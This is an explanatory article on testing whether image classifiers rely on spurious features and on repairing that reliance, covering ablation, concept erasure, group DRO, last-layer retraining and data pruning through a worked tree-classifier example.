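Researchers can test a unit's influence directly by setting its activation to zero (ablation) and seeing what changes. Bau and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a network that generates pictures of churches. They ranked the units in one layer by how well their activation maps matched the trees in the pictures, then switched off the top 20. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The pictures looked about as realistic as before, and parts of buildings appeared where trees had hidden them.

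This is good evidence that those units help draw trees, but nearly half the tree area remained, so they may not be the only ones. It also can't separate trunks from leaves, because the outlines marked whole trees. The earlier *GAN Dissection* (2018) compared units chosen for matching the outlines with units chosen for their measured effect on the picture. This distinction is useful because a unit can match trees without producing them.

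Switching units off can also damage features that were meant to be kept. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021), removing more units shrank a stain in a generated picture of a church but made the church and the trees look worse. If some of a tree classifier's "trunk" units also respond to leaves, switching them off will weaken its response to leaves too.

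A lack of effect is just as hard to interpret. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) recounts an earlier finding that removing units specific to one class hurt overall accuracy no more than removing other units. But overall accuracy can barely change even when accuracy on a small group falls sharply. Suppose a classifier answers "tree" when it detects a trunk or leaves, and we switch off its trunk units. Accuracy on Set A doesn't change, because every trunk there appears with leaves. On Set B, overall accuracy falls only from 99% to 98%, while accuracy on bare trees falls from 100% to zero.

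In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) call this situation overdetermination, meaning that several parts of a network are each enough to produce the same output. They cite work on language models in which removing an important component left the behaviour unchanged because other components could take over. The remedies are the same as for edited photographs. The investigator can switch off the trunk and leaf units together, or switch off the trunk units while showing the network a bare tree.

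### Erasing a concept

A network may spread a concept over many units, so switching off a few of them can leave most of the concept in place. Concept erasure instead removes directions from the activations. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced for language models in 2021, fits a linear probe for a concept, removes the direction the probe found, and repeats until a new probe does no better than chance. It then runs the rest of the network on the altered activations and measures how much the output changes. Removing the same number of random directions provides a control.

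LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, erases a concept in one step. It makes the smallest change to the activations, measured by average squared distance, that prevents a linear probe from doing better than giving every picture the same score. This requires the average activations to be the same for pictures with and without the concept.

That requirement causes trouble when features co-occur. In the two-signal example, the leaf signal averages 3 in photographs with a trunk and 0.5 in those without. As long as it survives intact, a probe can use it to predict trunks, so erasing "trunk" completely must also damage "leaves". Only one combination of the two signals can remain, 2.5 times the trunk signal minus the leaf signal:

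| Photograph in Set A | Leaf signal before | What remains after erasing "trunk" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tree | 3 | −0.5 |
| Canopy | 3 | −3 |
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 |

Before the alteration, whole trees and canopies had equally strong leaf signals. Afterwards, the difference in leaf signal between a whole tree and a car park is only a sixth of the difference between a canopy and a car park. A classifier that uses only leaves would probably start to reject whole trees, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it relied on trunks.

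The same erasure also removes too little. The remaining value averages −0.5 both with and without a trunk, so a linear probe can't use it to detect trunks. But the value is exactly −0.5 for every photograph of a whole tree and for no other photograph, so a later nonlinear layer of the network could still pick out the trunks.

If photographs of bare trees are available, the investigator can avoid damaging the leaf signal by calculating the erasure from 100 photographs each of whole trees, bare trees, leaves without trunks, and scenes with neither. Set B contains all four kinds. The leaf signal then averages 1.5 whether or not there is a trunk, so the erasure removes only the trunk signal. It helps to check this by testing a leaf probe before and after the erasure. If the probe's accuracy falls, the change in the network's output could come from either feature.

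If a network accepts either a trunk or leaves as evidence of a tree, even a clean erasure of one will have no effect on whole trees. As with ablation, the investigator needs to repeat the erasure on bare trees.

Erasing a suspected feature gives stronger evidence that the network relies on it when accuracy improves on images where the feature is misleading. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a trained network's activations into concept directions without labels for the spurious feature, then uses gradients to identify the directions that carry it. Suppressing those directions substantially raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, which general damage to the network would be unlikely to do.

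### Dead salmon and random networks

Méloux and colleagues argue that research on the inside of neural networks has problems similar to those in a 2009 brain-scanning experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. To demonstrate a similar problem in neural networks, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 film reviews to a language model with random weights. Several components of its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

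Their first safeguard is to repeat every analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If a probe finds trunks with 90% accuracy in the trained tree classifier and 88% in the random one, training has contributed little to that result. This check is especially necessary for image networks, since Hermann and Lampinen could recover colour perfectly from an untrained AlexNet. But the comparison tests only whether training produced the information. The later layers of a trained network can use a signal that was present before training, so a small difference doesn't show that the network ignores trunks.

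Searching thousands of units for the best match to "trunk" risks repeating the salmon's error, because some unit will match by chance. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms about construction hazards, guards against this by ranking autoencoder units for "worker" and "excavator" on one set of data and evaluating them on another. Using separate data does not protect against co-occurrence, however. If the ranking and evaluation data both come from Set A, a unit for leaves will match "trunk" equally well in both.

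Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that the available evidence often fits several explanations equally well. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, so that researchers would state which interventions it should predict, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors, and then report their uncertainty. They call this framework tentative, and it doesn't specify which interventions to choose. For the tree classifier, an explanation such as "this direction represents trunks" should at least predict what happens when the investigator removes the direction from the network's activations for pictures of bare trees, canopies and whole trees. Refitting the probe on different samples of photographs would show how much the direction varies, but if every sample comes from Set A, the probes may all give the same result and still be wrong about bare trees.

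## Reducing the reliance and checking the result

An investigator who finds that the tree classifier relies on leaves can change the training photographs, the weight each one gets in training, or part of the finished network. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the change worked. The table shows the scores of three simple rules on the invented Set B.

| Group | Photographs | Leaves | Trunk | Trunk or leaves |
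|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trees | 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tree canopies | 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Bare winter trees | 100 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hedges | 100 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Other non-trees | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every photograph counts equally | 10,200 | 98.0% | 90.2% | 99.0% |
| Every group counts equally | | 60% | 80% | 80% |

The leaf rule's overall accuracy is only one percentage point below that of the rule that accepts a trunk or leaves, although the leaf rule rejects every bare tree and the other rule accepts them all. Giving each group equal weight widens the gap to 20 points. Equal weighting also moves the trunk rule from last place to a tie for first, because the 1,000 canopies it misses now count no more than the 100 hedges it gets right.

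Worst-group accuracy is 0% for all three rules, which shows that each has a serious fault but not what the fault is. An investigator should therefore report the accuracy for every group. Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be lower than the true value when groups are small. Suppose a network is right about 90% of bare trees and 90% of hedges, and the test set has ten photographs of each. There is a 46% chance that the network will score 80% or less on at least one of the two groups.

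No rule that uses only trunks and leaves can classify every group correctly. A canopy and a hedge both show leaves and no trunk, so the rule has to treat them alike, and the best accuracy it can guarantee on both groups is 50%, by guessing at random. Ordinary training favours the canopies because there are ten times as many of them. Weighting the groups equally removes that preference, but no choice of weights lets the rule tell the two apart. The network needs a third feature, such as the straight top of a clipped hedge or the height of the leaves above the ground.

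### Collecting the missing photographs

The most direct fix is to add photographs that break the link between leaves and trees. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured how much such exceptions help by varying how often the background matched the bird in Waterbirds, a dataset of composite pictures of birds on land or water. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the background always matched in training, 73.8% when 5% of training images were exceptions, and 91.9% when bird and background were unrelated.

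New photographs can introduce a new shortcut. If all the bare trees come from snowy days in January and all the non-trees from summer, snow predicts "tree" perfectly. The investigator should also collect winter scenes without trees, and bare trees in more than one kind of weather.

### Giving rare groups more weight

Reweighting weights each photograph in inverse proportion to the size of its group. In Set B, one bare tree would count as much as 40 whole trees or 50 ordinary non-trees. Subsampling balances the groups by discarding photographs instead, but keeping 100 from each group would remove 9,700 of the 10,200.

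Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts how much each group counts during training. It minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss at that point, instead of the average loss. If that group is bare trees, their weight rises until the network improves on them and another group has the highest loss.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) found that group DRO fails on large networks without further precautions. A large network can fit every training photograph almost perfectly, so no group has a high training loss for the method to reduce, and the errors appear only on new photographs. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task when Sagawa and Hashimoto stopped training early or penalised large weights more than usual.

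Both reweighting and group DRO require someone to label trunks and leaves throughout the training set. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, avoids most of this work because it uses such labels only on a separate validation set, to choose its settings. It trains one network briefly, then trains another with extra weight on the photographs the first got wrong.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a repair that needs less computation. They train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer and freeze the rest. Then they fit a new last layer on a small set of images in which every group is equally common. The new layer is a logistic regression on the features that the frozen layers produce, and fitting it takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

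It can work only if the frozen layers still encode the neglected feature, as they did for Waterbirds. The network trained without exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when the birds were shown on plain grey. Some of its bird features may have come from earlier training on ImageNet, which includes bird classes.

The team also tested networks without this head start, using pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network scored 0% on its worst group. A new last layer could still use the bottom half well when that half showed other digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When the digit did not match the label in 1% of the training pictures, retraining the last layer worked for all three kinds of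 picture.

Bare trees also make up about 1% of Set B, so a network trained on it may well represent trunks even if it rejects bare oaks. Retraining is riskier for a network trained on Set A. The investigator can first test a trunk probe on bare trees and canopies to see whether the trunk signal reaches the last layer.

The table gives Kirichenko and colleagues' results for Waterbirds and for hair colour in CelebA, where blond men are the rare group. The averages weight each group by its share of the training set.

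| Method | Images that need group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Balanced subsample | training and validation | 89.1% | not given | 85.6% | not given |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
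| Last-layer retraining | validation | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that plain reweighting reaches 87.6% and 84.3% accuracy on the worst groups, slightly below subsampling. Every repair with a reported average accuracy lowered it, by 2.4 to 7.3 points.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, studied why such a simple method can match group DRO. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, the ordinary network scored 91.1% and the group DRO network 90%. With the last layer retrained, the special training methods beat ordinary training by no more than one or two points on all their datasets. Group DRO's advantage therefore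 seems to come mainly from how the last layer weights the features, not from better features. Ordinary training scored six points lower here than in the table, so small differences between papers mean little.

A balanced mix of groups in the retraining set is essential. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement when the held-out images had the same mix of groups as the training set. Earlier researchers had reported gains without group labels, but Hill and colleagues attribute these mostly to steps that indirectly balanced the groups.

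Retraining on a random tenth of Set B, with about 400 whole trees and ten bare ones, would therefore do little. Balancing that tenth would leave about 50 photographs for fitting the last layer of a ResNet-50, which weights 2,048 features. Kirichenko and colleagues handle small sets with a penalty that sets many weights to zero and by averaging ten fits, but more photographs of bare trees would help more.

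Freezing the earlier layers also limits how much retraining the last layer can help. When shape and texture conflicted, a network trained on ImageNet followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) concluded in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, on medical images, retraining the last layer can improve results for the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

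A more recent comparison, *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), applied several training methods to the same extracted features from Waterbirds and CelebA. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with ordinary training, and the averages for the robust methods ranged from 63% to 95%. These figures exclude 33 of 200 runs because they scored too low. Robust methods usually help, but the ranges overlap too much to predict the result from the choice of method alone.

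### Removing difficult photographs

Another way to change the balance is to delete photographs. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, argue that a network learns a shortcut mostly from images whose real subject is hard to recognise. They drew a line through 100 pictures of one class (0.2% of the training set). The network ignored the line when they chose the 100 easiest pictures, but when they chose the 100 hardest, it assigned almost every picture of another class to the first class if the picture had a line through it.

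Mulchandani and Kim trained a network to tell men from women on CelebA face photographs in which a tenth of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Deleting a few of the hardest photographs of men with glasses made the network much more accurate on women with glasses, but deleting up to 97% of the easiest ones didn't help.

They recommend deleting the hardest images in each class if nobody knows which images contain the shortcut, but warn against this when the shortcut is strong. In Set B, for example, bare trees and hedges are the hardest images for a network that relies on leaves, so deleting the hardest 2% of each class could remove all 200 of them and turn Set B back into Set A.

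For strong shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels and delete hard images only from the groups where the shortcut agrees with the class. This method scored 90.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds. They list group DRO at 86.0%, but it scored 91.4% in the table above, so pruning is not clearly better. In Set B, the method would delete the leafy trees that are hardest to recognise without their leaves. Those are probably the canopies, which the classifier still has to recognise.

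Many people train on a subset of their data to save computing time, which can accidentally change how much a network relies on a shortcut. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this effect on ten datasets in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. They scored each example by how wrong a trained network was about it, then kept 40% of the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy for three of the datasets.

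| Examples kept | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 74.6% | 78.5% | 38.3% |
| Random | 58.2% | 73.8% | 58.9% |
| Easiest | 30.2% | 58.6% | 79.0% |
| Random, with groups balanced | 83.3% | 78.5% | 71.1% |

Keeping hard examples usually preserved more of the exceptions, but it clearly backfired on CelebA and worked badly for very small subsets. The hardest examples include mislabelled and very unusual images as well as useful exceptions. When Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest within each group gave worse results than choosing at random. This fits Mulchandani and Kim's advice for strong shortcuts, so it is sensible to keep the bare trees in Set B as a group without favouring the strangest ones.

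Deleting photographs that contain a spurious pattern is safer before training than after. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tried to repair finished networks by training them for another 70 epochs without those photographs, but the networks still relied on the pattern about as much as before.

### Training on edited or generated images

If bare trees are hard to find, an investigator can erase the leaves from photographs of whole trees and add the results to the training set, still labelled "tree". The non-tree images need similar edits, or the network could learn that traces of editing indicate a tree. Such training can also overcorrect. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning, for example, made a vision-language model worse at ordinary questions.

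*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) generates the extra images without any group labels. It sorts each class into clusters of similar-looking images and fine-tunes an image generator to produce pictures from each cluster. Rare clusters get more of the new training images. The generator then makes a balanced set for retraining the last layer. Worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, a little below the results in the table above for group DRO, which uses group labels throughout.

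For Set B, this might turn 100 bare trees into thousands of pictures, though 100 real trees have limited variety. It would probably not help with Set A, which has no cluster of bare trees to copy.

### When one repair strengthens another shortcut

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a dataset has two shortcuts. Each picture in its UrbanCars dataset shows a city car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a truck, against a background and beside another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. The table gives accuracy on pictures with the same mix as the training set, then how many percentage points it drops when the background, the object or both don't match the car.

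| Method | Shortcut labels | Accuracy | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

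Group DRO with labels for the object alone almost eliminated reliance on the object but doubled the loss from a wrong background. This is because city cars beside a cow, a rare group, still have a city background 95% of the time. The network can therefore do better on that group by relying more on the background.

The repair still reduced the accuracy lost when both cues were wrong from 69.2 to 54.9 points. Labelling both shortcuts worked much better, but accuracy on the usual mix fell to 91.6%. Balanced subsampling with both labels reduced that accuracy to 71.1%, because the rarest combinations make up only 0.25% of the training set.

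Training on edited images had a milder version of the problem. It eliminated the accuracy drop from a wrong object but slightly increased the drop from a wrong background, from 15.3 to 16.0 points. Li and colleagues got better results by training a separate last layer for each kind of edit, along with a classifier that estimates how much weight to give each layer. Accuracy then fell by only 5.9 points when both cues were wrong. However, their edits swapped backgrounds and objects, the same cues the test varies, so the method may do less well on a shortcut that nobody has identified.

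### What leaves are worth

Leaves are real evidence of a tree, and a classifier that ignored them would miss every canopy in Set B. The trunk rule is more accurate than the leaf rule only where bare trees and hedges together outnumber canopies, as they might in January. The repair should therefore teach the network to use trunks as well as leaves.

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, measured this trade-off on COCO photographs. They chose the 20 kinds of object whose recognition depended most on something that usually appears with them. Skis, for example, appear with a person in 2,180 training images and without one in 29. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, repeated the experiments with their own code because the original wasn't available. The scores are mean average precision, which is high when a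 classifier ranks images that contain the object above those that don't.

| Training method | Without companion, original | Without companion, repeat | With companion, original | With companion, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 23.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Delete images that show both | 28.4 | 29.0 | 28.7 | 59.6 |
| Tenfold weight on objects without their companion | 30.4 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
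| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |

The gap between 24.5 and 66.2 overstates the value of context, because average precision also falls when the object is rare. The test set has 984 images of skis with a person and only nine of skis without one. Comparing methods within a column avoids this problem.

Deleting the images that show both objects improved recognition of the object by itself but reduced accuracy on ordinary images. The loss was 37.5 points in the original experiment and 5.4 in a second team's repeat, so only its direction is reliable. Extra weight reduced accuracy by about five points in both experiments.

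Singh and colleagues designed feature splitting to avoid this drawback. When an object appears without its companion during training, the method replaces half of the features entering the last layer with their recent average, so the network must learn the object from the other half. For all other images it uses every feature. Recognition without the companion improved by about four points in both experiments, and recognition with the companion barely changed. But Kim and colleagues found a slight drop instead of a gain on a dataset of animal attributes.

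The equivalent for the tree classifier would be to learn from bare trees using half of its features and from leafy trees using all of them. The network can use leaves whenever they are visible.

### Checking the repair on new photographs

The final test of whether a repair worked needs photographs that weren't used to repair the network or choose its settings. Suppose an investigator compares 20 settings on ten bare trees, and each setting really gets 70% of bare trees right. If their errors are independent, there is a 44% chance that at least one setting will score 100%. If the chosen network then gets all of 100 new bare trees right, its true error rate on similar trees is probably below 3%. If it were tested on only ten new trees and got them all right, that limit would be 26%.

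The new test photographs should also include tree species and places that the old ones lack, because a classifier repaired using photographs of bare oaks may still fail to recognize bare birches. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the rare groups in Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods.

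The investigator should also repeat the erasure tests on the new photographs, because good accuracy on bare trees doesn't show what the network now relies on. Erasing the leaves from a whole tree should lower the score much less than it did before the repair, but erasing both the leaves and the trunk should still lower it sharply. If erasing both doesn't, something else in the picture now produces the answer "tree".

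The test set should include images that would reveal likely replacements for the old shortcut, such as snowy fields without trees. It also needs telegraph poles and lamp posts, because every trunk in Set B belongs to a tree, and a network that learned to accept any upright post would pass all the tests on bare trees.
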